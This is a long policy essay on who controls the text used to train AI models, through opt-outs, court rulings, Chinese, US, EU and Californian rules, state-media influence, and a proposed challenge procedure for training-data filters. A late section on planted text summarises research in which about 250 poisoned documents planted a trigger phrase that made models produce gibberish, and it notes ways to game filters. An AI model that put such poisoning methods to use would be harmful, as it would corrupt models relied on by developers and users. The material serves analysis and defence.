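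In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, made the best-known measurement of how much text owners have withheld. They checked the sites behind Google's C4 corpus. Robots.txt files fully barred AI crawlers from about 5% of its text, but from about 28% of the text from the most important and actively maintained sources. News publishers were prominent among those refusing. The restricted share of C4 was 45% when counting sites that forbade crawling in their terms of service, which software can't easily read. These shares have probably changed since.

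Leaving out text from sites that have opted out seems to do little harm to a small model's general knowledge. Dongyang Fan and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL reported in 2025 that models with 1.5 billion weights learned general facts about equally well with or without it. Performance fell in specialised fields such as biomedicine when the researchers also excluded major publishers.

*MixtureVitae*, the low-risk corpus that favours public-domain and openly licensed text, gave a similar result. Nguyen and colleagues trained models of up to 1.7 billion weights on it, and the largest came close to models trained on ordinary web collections, though models trained on the best of those collections still did better. The comparison somewhat overstates how well the licensed text performs, because the team also added many worked examples in mathematics and code, where its models did best. We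 can learn little from either experiment about larger models, or about losses that general benchmarks miss, such as local news.

Robots.txt has other weaknesses as a way of giving or refusing consent. Whoever runs a site controls the file, so a writer can't use it to withdraw an essay that a stranger has reposted elsewhere. A refusal added today doesn't cover copies that crawlers made years ago unless developers check the current file before training, and it doesn't change a model that has already been trained. The clinic with the sexual-health page can use the file to keep its advice out of a corpus, but it can't make a developer include the page.

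The larger difference from *Mahmoud* is that a newspaper's opt-out affects everyone who uses the model. A parent who opts out keeps only one child from hearing the story, while a newspaper's opt-out leads the developer to exclude its articles even for users who would have wanted them. For readers, this is closer to a publisher refusing to sell to the only library in town than to a child leaving the classroom, though it may be entirely fair to the newspaper, which owns its work.

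### Users can only change models

Users have no equivalent of the Montgomery County form. They can't ask a model to answer as if it had never learned from the part of the corpus they object to, because training on every document adjusted the same weights. Telling the model to avoid a subject changes its answers but not what it learned. Hawkins County's youngest pupils were in a similar position because the readers were mixed into the whole school day.

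The Allen Institute's experimental FlexOlmo (2025) offers a limited opt-out. Its developers trained separate modules on separate datasets, so an operator can switch one off. This works only for datasets kept apart from the start, and all the modules still depend on a shared model trained on public text. EngGPT2, from the Italian company Engineering Group, also uses only a fraction of its weights at a time, but it doesn't match them to particular sources. Each layer has 64 groups of weights called experts, and software chooses eight of them for each token.

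For most people, then, the closest thing to an opt-out is using a different model. If groups that disagree could each have their own model, they might not need to agree on a corpus.

A regional government or a large church could afford the computing to train its own model. Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026) estimate in *EngGPT2* that the computing for their model cost about €500,000, excluding salaries, with nearly all of it spent on pretraining. They trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, about a quarter of them from Italian text. However, the model is comparable to others with 8 to 16 billion weights, so a user who switched to it from a leading commercial assistant would have a much less capable one. That loss would be a burden on objectors, as private school fees are, and Alito did not accept that families should have to pay those fees.

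A group that wants something added could train an open model a little further on its own texts. This costs less than pretraining again, and late additions worked well in the experiment by Tice and colleagues. Removal is harder, because reliably keeping a model from learning something requires filtering the corpus and pretraining again. Doing this for every objector would be absurd, since even the 56 families in Montgomery County had objections ranging from Homer to police brutality.

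New models also tend to learn from the same web pages as the old ones. In *MixtureVitae*, Nguyen and colleagues set out to avoid the usual indiscriminate scraping, but they took part of their web text from three datasets that other teams had assembled, and much of the rest was text written by other models. Developers also borrow each other's filtering standards, as Meituan did from OpenAI. Ten models may therefore have been trained on much the same text, and someone choosing among them can't tell without better disclosure.

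Users often don't choose their AI assistant. An employer buys one for the whole staff, or a school district signs a contract for all its pupils, and anyone who refuses to use it may fall behind at work or in class. These users are in much the same position as the Hawkins County boy whose family couldn't afford another school. An institution could partly fix this by licensing two models trained on clearly different corpora and letting people pick, which would cost far less than training a new one. That would help the individual objector, but a clerk who switched models would still deal with colleagues, newspapers and government offices that used the other one.

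## Can a government set the content of training data?

People who can't choose their AI assistant might want a government to supervise its training data, as Texas supervises textbooks. China already regulates training data. Doing so would be much harder in the United States, because the First Amendment restrains school boards but tends to protect private companies that select other people's words.

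### Readers' rights and companies' rights

Steven Pico could sue the Island Trees school board because it was part of government. Someone who thinks OpenAI or Anthropic filtered a political view out of its training data has no such claim against the company, even if an email proves the motive. They might have a case if government officials were behind the removal. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that officials can't coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing views on the government's behalf.

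Companies can also use their own free speech rights to challenge a law that requires them to include certain material. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), about social media laws that Florida and Texas passed in 2021. The Texas law barred large platforms from removing or demoting posts because of the views in them. Texas's governor had accused the platforms of silencing conservatives.

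The Fifth Circuit had sided with Texas, reasoning that a platform's choice of posts is "not speech". The justices disagreed. They cited a 1974 ruling that Florida could not make a newspaper print a politician's reply to criticism, and a 1995 ruling that Massachusetts could not make the organisers of a St Patrick's Day parade admit a gay group. The court reasoned that compiling other people's speech is a form of expression, and that a state can't override the compiler to correct a bias, because it is "no job for government to decide what counts as the right balance".

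Much of this reasoning applies to a training corpus. The parade organisers let in almost everyone but kept their right to exclude the few they disliked. A compiler can have this right without agreeing with everything it includes. *AI + 1A* (Bartholdi, 2026), a paper from the think tank TechFreedom, concludes that *Moody* protects AI companies' choices about which training data to use.

A rule like the Texas one would also work badly for training data, because it would push developers towards the crudest filters. The state's lawyer told the justices that a platform could remove all posts about Al-Qaeda but could not remove only the favourable ones. Under the same rule, a developer could keep using the Shutterstock word list, which rejects any page containing "sex" whatever its viewpoint. But a more careful classifier, which removed racist propaganda and kept articles criticising it, would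 be illegal.

### What *Moody* left open

The court sent both cases back without striking down either law, because the lower courts had considered only main feeds such as Facebook's, although the laws might also cover email or payment apps. Justice Clarence Thomas complained that everything the majority wrote about the feeds was therefore unnecessary. Lower courts will probably follow the majority's reasoning anyway, but they will have to decide whether a training corpus is enough like a feed for it to apply.

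One difference is that the public doesn't read a corpus. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court distinguished newspapers and parades from hosts that express nothing, such as a shopping mall that had to allow leafleting and law schools that had to admit military recruiters. A developer that keeps its corpus secret can't easily claim that its choice of web pages sends a message. It could reply that the choice reaches the public through the model's answers, but courts haven't settled whether those are speech either. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026) argues that many of them are. It also reports that the first court to face the question was "not prepared" to say so, and that the case then settled.

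Automation is another difference. The majority did not rule on feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users do online, without any independent standard for content. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought that if people decide to remove posts backing a candidate and write an algorithm to find them, the Constitution protects their decision. She was unsure whether it also protects a company that uses an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and lets the tool determine what that means.

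Many developers build their filters in much the way that worried Barrett. FineWeb-Edu, for example, used Llama 3 to rate the educational value of text. Its developers wrote Llama's instructions, so a court could still find a human choice there. But a company would have a stronger claim if its staff had compiled a blocklist by hand.

McBrien (2024), a lawyer at the privacy group EPIC, in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, reads *Moody* as covering only curation that enforces a platform's content guidelines. Illinois is testing a similar idea in a lawsuit against TikTok. It says the company's algorithm is meant only to keep people using the app, whatever the subject of the content. The lawsuit has survived TikTok's free speech defence at an early stage, according to JOLT Digest, a Harvard law journal's commentary site.

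On this reading, the law would protect a harm filter that enforces a written policy, but might not protect the formula the Olmo team used to set its mix of topics. That formula selected the proportions likely to produce the best scores on a set of tests, much as TikTok's algorithm selects whatever keeps people watching. Governments might then be freer to regulate how much science a corpus contains than whether it contains hate speech.

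*Moody* also leaves room for laws with other aims. In 1997 the court upheld a rule that cable companies must carry local television stations, because its purpose was to keep the stations in business rather than to balance opinions. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) proposes that governments require developers to filter out malicious or harmful material, mainly to stop models acquiring dangerous abilities. A narrow requirement to remove instructions for making biological weapons would have a better chance in court than one about political bias. The state would still have to justify the requirement's breadth, since filters like those O'Brien and colleagues tested also remove harmless text.

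Users might have a claim against such laws too. Even Judge Duncan, who ruled against the library users in Llano County, accepted that governments may not come between private speakers and willing listeners. A state that censored a company's model would arguably be doing that.

### Approval: China's rules

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public. Developers must use lawful sources and take steps to make their training data more accurate, objective and diverse. The rules also cover what the services produce. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, quote a requirement that output match "socialist core values" and a ban on "harming the nation's image". *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* describes the rules as an extension of the country's digital censorship.

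A technical standard from early 2024, TC260-003, set numerical thresholds for the duties about data. Before collecting from a source, a developer must check a sample of it. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", the developer may not use the source. The developer checks again after collecting the data, then filters everything with keywords, classifiers and human inspection. The keyword list must have at least 10,000 entries.

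To pass the final assessment, people must inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items and find at least 96% of them acceptable. Software must check at least another 10% of the data, with a pass rate of 98%. The standard lists 31 risks to look for, from subversion of state power to racial discrimination and copyright infringement. A national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

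China's system is the closest thing to a textbook adoption board for training data, and sampling lets it handle large corpora quite well. If 4% of a corpus broke the rules, a random sample of 4,000 documents would usually give an estimate between about 3.4% and 4.6%, whether the corpus held a million documents or a billion. Inspectors in any country could use the same method to look for child abuse material or leaked medical records. China's system is repressive because of what its inspectors look for.

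The 5% limit can also exclude a whole source because of a small part of what it publishes. If 6 of every 100 articles in a newspaper criticise the Communist Party, a developer could lose the other 94 as well. A developer unsure where the line is has good reason to drop the newspaper before anyone checks, just as American textbook publishers leave out passages that might annoy a board.

China supplements its data rules with tests of what models say. Ball and Hackemann cite reports that its internet regulator makes companies prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe". Companies must also supply 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model has to refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Party. Authorities have also assembled approved text, including a "mainstream values corpus" from the Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*.

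An American state that required official approval for a training corpus would face legal problems under *Moody* if its criteria concerned opinions. Even with less political criteria, officials would have wide discretion over choices that few outsiders could check, and both conditions made capture easier in Texas.

### Purchasing: the American order on "woke AI"

The US government has more freedom when it buys a model than when it regulates one. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful, acknowledge uncertainty, and are neutral, not favouring "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

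The order works much as the Texas textbook list did before 2025, when the board's power rested mainly on money. A company can ignore the principles and still sell to other customers. The company's right to free speech doesn't oblige the government to buy from it, and the government speech doctrine may give officials further protection when they choose tools for their own work.

The two principles apply to a model's answers, not its training data. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into those answers unless the user asks for the judgements or can readily see them. A vendor can also comply by being open about such judgements, for example by disclosing its system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation). The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.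 Under the guidance, agencies ask vendors for documents such as a model card or data card, which may describe the training data in general terms. Neither the order nor the guidance limits what the training data may contain.

It is also unlikely to change corpora indirectly, the way Texas's requirements spread to other states' textbooks. A developer can satisfy a federal buyer cheaply by changing the system prompt for that customer or tuning a separate version, without redoing the expensive pretraining. But if a developer did change its corpus to win federal contracts, the change would affect all its customers.

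The order has weaker safeguards than the Texas procedure for textbooks. Agencies decide through contracts whether a model is neutral enough, and the people who use its answers have no formal part in the decision. A later president could withdraw the order without Congress's approval.

### Disclosure: Europe and California

Disclosure laws let developers choose the text but make them describe it. The European Union's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a summary of its training content. This rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers who don't comply.

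Small developers have to comply as well. The Act imposes extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Italian model EngGPT2 used less than a hundredth of that, but Ciarfaglia and colleagues accept that it counts as a general-purpose model, so it still needs a summary.

In its template, the Commission asks developers to name the largest public datasets they used and the web domains that supplied the most text, in most cases the top 10%. It also asks how they removed illegal content, but not what scoring rules or thresholds their quality filters used. OpenAI's vague summary for GPT-6 Astra shows how little a reader may learn from a completed template.

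California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since January 2026, takes a similar approach. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reprints the twelve topics developers must address, which include the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer paid for the datasets, and whether they contain personal information or copyrighted work. Another topic is any "cleaning, processing, or other modification" and its purpose. That could cover filters, but the law requires only a high-level summary, and a developer might satisfy it in a sentence or two. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

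Elon Musk's company xAI sued California over its training data law in the last days of 2025. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported xAI's claim that the law was a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", since datasets are valuable partly because competitors can't see them. The company also said California was forcing it to speak and trying to influence its models' opinions by targeting their training data.

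On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they give customers information about a product. A state can require such speech if the law directly advances a substantial public interest and isn't broader than necessary. Bernal found it hard to believe that no customer would learn anything useful from a summary. Someone choosing a model for medical work, for example, might want to know whether it was trained on medical data.

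He also saw nothing in the law's text to suggest that California wanted to change what models output. If a legislature announced that it was collecting summaries to pressure developers into balancing their data, its law would be much easier to attack.

The ruling is provisional. Bernal wrote that xAI had a "distinct possibility of prevailing", because evidence might later show that the summaries don't help customers much. The company appealed, and the law remains in force in the meantime. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reported the state's defence of the law, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* announced a brief supporting California on the free speech claim. The Ninth Circuit heard from xAI on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision ten days later, according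 to Popular AI.

*Moody* suggests how much such laws could require. The Florida law required platforms to give users a reason each time they removed a post, and the Eleventh Circuit thought explaining millions of decisions a day would be too burdensome. The Supreme Court did not decide that question but said that a duty to explain is unconstitutional if it unduly burdens expression. The Olmo team discarded more than 240 billion documents, so a law requiring a written reason for each would probably fail if courts treat corpora as speech. Publishing the blocklist and the classifier's instructions would be far less work, though a developer could still object that they are trade secrets.

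### Governments already write some of the corpus

Even where no law governs training data, governments affect it through what they publish. In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this in China, where the Party's publicity department sends newspapers scripts to print. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles based on such scripts and 198,872 more from an app that teaches users Xi Jinping's political thought.

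The researchers then looked for long passages from these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset drawn largely from Common Crawl. About 3.1 million documents matched, which was 1.64% of the total but 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the copied text. Deduplication might not remove it either, because a blog post that quotes half of a scripted article is not a full copy.

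The team tested whether commercial models had learned from this material by giving them the first ten words of distinctive phrases from state media and asking them to continue. The models correctly completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of the Chinese web.

The team also gave Meta's open model Llama 2 a little more training on three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar subjects and dates, and ordinary web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions in Chinese about China's government more favourably than the original model almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects. The original model answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China was a democracy.

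Llama 2's original training data contained little Chinese, so the articles probably changed it more than they would change a model trained on a large Chinese corpus. The researchers therefore looked for the same pattern in commercial models. They asked GPT-3.5 political questions in Chinese and in English, translated the answers into one language and had nine assistants compare them without knowing the original language of each. For questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language version more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. For other questions, they chose it about half the time, as they would by guessing. With another model as the judge, the figure for questions about China was 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus.

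People who write in Chinese may simply be more favourable to China than people who write in English, even when they aren't following a script. To address this, the team compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of a language. Models responding in a country's language tended to be more favourable to its government if its press was less free. This is only a correlation, and countries with unfree media differ from others in many ways. But together with the Llama experiment, it makes state media a likely cause of at least part of the slant. The models in the main tests are now old, though the team repeated several of the studies on the models that were newest when the paper came out in May 2026.

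Waight and colleagues think this influence has so far been mostly unintentional, but they warn that governments now have a reason to pursue it. State outlets often make their articles free to read, while many independent newspapers use paywalls or tell AI crawlers not to collect their articles. Each newspaper that opts out increases state media's share of the remaining text, so a law that strengthens opt-outs could also help foreign propagandists.

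### The same tools serve censors

Ball and Hackemann argue that AI safety researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors. A filter that can keep information about bomb-making out of a model can also keep out information about a massacre, and nothing in the method stops its operator from using it that way. Keyword lists are enough to remove mentions of a particular event. Classifiers can also remove more abstract viewpoints, and they are becoming easier to build as language models improve.

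They compare filtering with two other ways of controlling a model. Instructions and output checks take few resources but change the model only superficially. Tuning takes more, and its effects last longer, though skilled users can often undo them. Filtering the corpus requires access to the whole training process, a lot of computing power and expert staff, but its effects go deepest because the model never learns the material. They cite a 2024 *Financial Times* report that Chinese companies begin their censorship by removing problematic text from the training data.

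The fine-tuning experiments by O'Brien and colleagues support the claim about depth. Their filtered models could still use facts that a user supplied, but a government that also controls search engines and newspapers can keep users from finding those facts.

But a censor may have better tools than filtering. Ball and Hackemann describe Chinese chatbots that refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, and a company can train a model to refuse without changing its pretraining data. Experiments by Waight and by Tice and colleagues suggest that adding favourable text may also work better than deleting hostile text. So abandoning data filters would do little to stop a determined government, and would remove a useful protection against weapons misuse. Ball and Hackemann don't propose abandoning them. They want more competition between models, better audits and public education.

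Their definition of misuse also covers companies, because it includes any use that serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who can't see or challenge the decision. Their example is Musk, who publicly promised to "fix" answers from his chatbot Grok that he disagreed with.

That example is also the best argument for some public control. If governments stay out entirely, a few companies decide what goes into the training data for products used by more than a billion people, who can't vote those companies out. The Texas board's mistakes were at least public, and voters replaced its majority. In *Moody*, the justices acknowledged a similar complaint about powerful newspapers but thought government control of their content would be worse. Newspaper readers can see what an editor has printed and compare it with a rival paper, but users of a model can't inspect its corpus. The case for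 disclosure is therefore stronger for training data than it was for newspapers, though the case for dictating content is not.

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest going further than a public summary. Above some threshold, developers would have to show their datasets to an outside evaluator, who could examine blocklists and cutoffs without publishing them for competitors or spammers to exploit. They don't prescribe a single definition of harmful text, partly because a model may need to see racist writing to recognise and counter it. An evaluator could discover that a blocklist had wrongly labelled the clinic a pornography site, but someone would still need the authority to have the clinic removed from the list.

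## Could a library-style challenge procedure work for a training corpus?

Someone who objects to a library book can fill in a form, and a committee then reads the book, compares it with a published policy and answers in writing. A clinic that finds its website on an AI developer's blocklist has no such form. A similar procedure could let outsiders question a filter, but it would only work if people could read the disputed material.

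Nobody can read a whole corpus. The top size category for text in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) starts at 10 trillion tokens. At 1,000 tokens a document, that is 10 billion documents. A person who gave each one a minute would need about 83,000 working years of 2,000 hours. The Olmo team discarded more than 240 billion documents, which would take about two million working years to read at the same rate.

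A decision about one page would rarely change what a model learns, but a rule, such as a word list, can affect millions of pages. A challenge therefore has to target a rule, a source or a whole category of text. Privacy is an exception, because someone whose medical record is in a corpus should be able to get that page removed without proving anything about the rest.

### How archivists choose in bulk

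*Lessons from Archives* (Jo and Gebru, 2019) proposes that people who assemble training data should borrow methods from archivists, who have long had to choose among more papers than they could read. It describes the process at the Hoover archives in California. Committees write a mission statement, which sets the archive's subjects, and a more detailed policy on what to collect and where to look. Curators then judge whether each collection on offer is rare, authentic and likely to be valuable to later generations. Finally, staff go through the collection by folder or document and may discard items that are private or irrelevant.

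Archivists also record how they reached these decisions. Jo and Gebru want dataset makers to do the same for the data they leave out as well as the data they add. Without such a record, nobody could check a complaint about a filter.

Jo and Gebru tried out their ideas on WebText, the 8 million documents that OpenAI used to train GPT-2. OpenAI had gathered pages that Reddit users linked to, and American Reddit users were disproportionately young, male and urban. Jo and Gebru drafted a mission statement describing how WebText was made, and another for a companion dataset of English from Americans who seldom write online. Building the companion would mean recording oral histories and sending staff to rural areas. They admit that such methods are expensive at scale, and that careful selection gives curators a lot of power. But they argue that several layers of review still spread that power more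 widely than leaving the choice to one engineer would.

Open projects have adopted some of these ideas. *An archival perspective on pretraining data* (Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues, 2024) compared four well-known datasets. The project that built ROOTS, the corpus behind the BLOOM model, involved more than 1,000 researchers from 60 countries and released a tool for searching the corpus. The Allen Institute documented many of its decisions about the Dolma corpus and invited people to ask for their personal information to be removed. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) collected openly licensed text from 30 sources, selecting by source as archivists do.

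Large companies have mostly not followed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on what they disclose, and training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though new questions and companies in the index may explain part of the fall. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for the summaries of training content that EU law requires. By 12 January 2026 they had found five, none from a major developer, though OpenAI has since published one.

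All the requests in Desai and colleagues' comparison were to remove material. None of the four datasets appears to have had a procedure for arguing that a filter had removed too much.

### A complaint about a word list

Suppose a health charity complains that a developer's list of banned words removes medical pages about transgender people. This is plausible because an audit that Desai and colleagues cite found that the word list used to filter Google's C4 corpus disproportionately removed text mentioning sexual minorities.

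The developer would first need to publish a selection policy to judge the list against. A promise to "remove harmful content" is too vague, because almost any removal would satisfy it. A useful policy might state that the list exists to remove pornography, that medical information should stay in, and that the developer will accept mistakes in no more than 5% of removals. EU law doesn't require anything so specific, because the European Commission's template leaves out "data selection practices".

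A challenge procedure also has to specify who may complain. Libraries serve a town or a school, but people all over the world use the same model. In *Data Governance in Open Source AI*, Tarkowski (2025) argues that affected communities and organisations that look after data should have a say alongside developers. The simplest rule would be to accept complaints from anyone who can name the filter and the kind of text it removes.

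The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, already has a complaint tool, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Any person or organisation can use it to report a suspected breach of the rules the office enforces, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai. The charity could probably use it to report a missing summary, but not a word list that removes too much. The Commission also recommends that developers tell copyright holders, on request, whether they used material from a particular website. The clinic could ask about its page, but developers are free not to answer.

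Once the developer accepts the complaint, its staff would search the pages the list removed for terms related to transgender people and health, then draw a random sample of 500 from the matches. A sample of all the removed pages would probably be mostly pornography, with few relevant ones.

They can do this only if the developer has kept some of the text it rejected. If the Olmo team had saved one rejected page in every thousand, labelled with the rule that removed it, it would have had about 240 million pages. At roughly 5 kilobytes each, they would fit on an ordinary hard drive. (Some material, such as child sexual abuse images, would be illegal to keep.)

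Three people who don't work for the developer then read each page. They shouldn't know what the filter did with it, so the developer mixes in some pages that the list let through. One reader might be a doctor and another transgender. Archivists already consult experts and affected groups about offensive material, but Desai and colleagues warn that this work can burden people who are already marginalised. The developer should at least pay the readers. At three minutes a page, the 500 removals would take three readers 75 hours in total.

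Suppose the readers conclude that the list wrongly blocked 50 of the 500 pages. That is 10%, twice the limit in the policy, so a panel upholds the complaint and publishes its reasons, with examples. The developer could then drop the words that cause the most mistakes, or exempt pages that another classifier labels as medical. The change would take effect when the developer next trains a model.

Either side could appeal to reviewers who had no part in building the filter or making the first decision. The reviewers should have to apply the published policy, unlike the Escambia school board when it removed *And Tango Makes Three*. After a final decision, the developer could refuse further complaints about the same rule and the same kind of text until it changed the rule or built a new corpus.

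### What a sample of 500 can show

In a random sample of 500 pages, an error rate of 10% has a margin of about 2.6 percentage points either way at 95% confidence (1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 500)). If the word list had removed 2 million pages that matched the search, roughly 150,000 to 250,000 of those removals would be mistakes. Halving the margin would require a sample four times as large.

The charity would probably also want to know what share of the good medical text the corpus had lost, which this sample can't show. Suppose the list removed 200,000 good medical pages. That would be about 4% of the total if the developer kept another 5 million, but 80% if it kept only 50,000. To estimate the share, the readers would also need a sample of the pages the developer kept.

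To show unequal treatment, the charity would need to compare these pages with removed medical pages about other people. If two samples of 500 pages had error rates of 10% and 6%, the 4-point gap would have a margin of error of about 3.4 points, which would be fairly weak evidence of a difference.

The readers could also miss rare subjects. If none of the 500 pages was about cancer screening for transgender men, such pages could still make up as much as 0.6% of the removals, or 12,000 of the 2 million. The readers would also miss anything the search terms didn't match, and any page that a crawler or site blocklist had excluded before the word list was applied. But some wrongly removed pages would have failed a later quality filter anyway. Developers can check this easily by running the 500 pages through the remaining filters.

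The effect on the model is harder to judge. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, a 2024 study that trained 28 models with 1.5 billion weights each, found that the effects of different filters were not predictable from the characteristics of the text. So the developer can't tell from a 10% error rate whether a model gives worse answers about hormone treatment. The developer could train two small models, one on data filtered with the word list and one on data without that filter, and ask both the same medical questions. But small models get many medical questions wrong whatever their training data, so this test might miss a real difference.

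The readers may also disagree about what counts as a mistake, as the two linguistics students did over advertisements for sex work. The panel should publish how often the readers disagreed. If they disagreed on most of the 50 pages, the complaint is about the policy, and a larger sample won't resolve it.

### Changing a model that already exists

If the charity wins, it may not have to wait for a new model, because a developer can train an existing one further on the restored pages. Tice and colleagues found that adding data late in training worked well, though they tested a model's behaviour, not its medical knowledge.

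Removing a text from a finished model without repeating all of pretraining is much harder. Researchers call this machine unlearning, which aims for a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the text. Developers could divide a corpus into parts, train a separate model on each and retrain only the model whose part contained the text, but this usually makes the combined system less capable.

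Cheaper methods adjust the finished model's weights until it does badly on the unwanted subject, but the knowledge may still be there. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts and retrained them on some of those facts. The models' accuracy on the remaining facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. The same year, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that compressing a model, as companies often do to run it more cheaply, could undo the unlearning. The models showed 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget before compression and 83% after it.

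Later unlearning methods may do better on tests like these, and a challenger who is offered unlearning as a remedy should ask for the results. Imperfect unlearning may still be enough for some complaints. For example, a person who wants a model to stop giving out their home address may not mind that an expert with the weights could recover it, as long as the company keeps the weights private.

Withdrawing a dataset doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded, either. The Pile, a corpus made by the nonprofit EleutherAI, went offline after a copyright complaint about a collection of books in it. Desai and colleagues reported in 2024 that it was still widely used.

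### Planted text, mass complaints and secrets

The more a developer explains about its filters, the easier it may be to get text past them. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that attackers can alter pages on commonly scraped sites with little money or skill. Attackers may not need to alter many pages. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included planted documents. About 250 planted documents were enough to make the models produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase.

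A spammer with a copy of the quality classifier can keep rewriting a page until it passes. Knowing that a word list made mistakes in 10% of a sample would help the spammer far less. A developer could therefore publish its policy, word lists and decisions, but show its classifiers only to the panel.

Attackers could also distort the sample. Someone who wanted a word list abolished could post thousands of harmless pages full of the listed words, making the list seem more error-prone than it normally is. Limiting the number of pages sampled from any one website would make this harder.

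Mass complaints have overwhelmed some library committees, which have to read every challenged book. Complaints about a corpus are easier to combine, since reviewers would need only one sample of pages to assess a thousand complaints about the same word list and the same kind of page. But campaigners could complain about hundreds of kinds of page, and each kind would need a separate sample.

A regulator would struggle to do all this reading itself. The EU unit that evaluates AI models has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If all 36 did nothing else for a year, they could read the samples for about 960 challenges. Developers would need to do most of the reading, starting with the complaints that affect the most pages.

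AI could read far more pages than people can. But many filters were trained on language models' judgements, so an AI reader might repeat the filters' mistakes. People would still have to read a random sample of the pages and check the AI's judgements against their own.

Some removals can't be fully explained in public. A biology teacher might reasonably ask how much ordinary virology a developer had removed with a filter like those O'Brien and colleagues tested. If the developer answered by publishing a sample of the removed documents, it would release some of the dangerous ones too. Vetted readers could instead examine the sample in private, perhaps at the outside evaluator that Hausenloy and colleagues propose, and publish only the error rate and the general subjects of the mistakes.

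British courts do something similar in some national security cases, where a lawyer with security clearance sees secret evidence on behalf of someone who isn't allowed to see it. After that, the two can barely discuss the case. The biology teacher would likewise have to trust readers who couldn't say much about what they had read.

### Should a challenge be able to demand inclusion?

People file library challenges to have books removed, but the charity in the example wants pages put back. A corpus procedure should allow requests like this, because developers reject far more text than they keep. The charity is also only asking the developer to follow its own policy.

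Some text is missing because nobody collected it. Archivists call such gaps "silences", and some have tried to fill them by sending equipment to rural areas so that people can digitise old recordings. A filter audit can't find text that never reached the filter, so a challenger would have to show the gap another way, such as by searching the corpus for a dialect and finding almost nothing.

A right to have particular pages included would be useful to advertisers and propagandists, since even a small, well-aimed addition can change a model. An American company could probably also challenge a law that created such a right, on the reasoning in *Moody*. It would be safer to let challengers show that a kind of text is missing. The developer would then have to look for some, choosing the pages itself, or explain in writing why it won't.

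People who want a whole category removed should have to meet the same standard of evidence, with a sample drawn from the pages the developer kept. Suppose someone complains that a health forum spreads false medical advice, and readers find such advice on 10% of the sampled pages. Removing the whole forum would also remove the other pages, about 90% of the total, so the developer could try a narrower filter first.

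Some people would prefer to stay out of a corpus. Jo and Gebru describe Mukurtu, an archive system that lets indigenous communities decide who can see and circulate their material. A support forum for transgender patients might want the training data to include clinics' advice but not its members' conversations. If the charity's complaint succeeded, the developer should still ask the forum before restoring its pages.

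## What would make a decision about training data legitimate?

A charity can use a challenge procedure to show that a word list breaks a developer's policy, but not to ask why the developer should be the one to write that policy. People who lose an argument about schoolbooks may accept the outcome because they could vote on who decided it, because experts decided it, because they got a fair hearing and an explanation, or because they were free to go elsewhere. American schools have relied on each of these reasons at some point. All four are harder to apply when one model serves people in nearly every country.

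### Voters

Texans who disliked the compulsory reading list could vote against the board members. They didn't have to prove that the members had bad motives, as Steven Pico would have had to do in court. In November 2026 Democrats won a majority of the board's seats, more than three years before any child has to read from the list.

Arkansas voters directly approved a ban on teaching evolution in 1928, and it lasted 40 years. A majority that controls schoolbooks can keep the next generation from learning what they would need to know to disagree with it.

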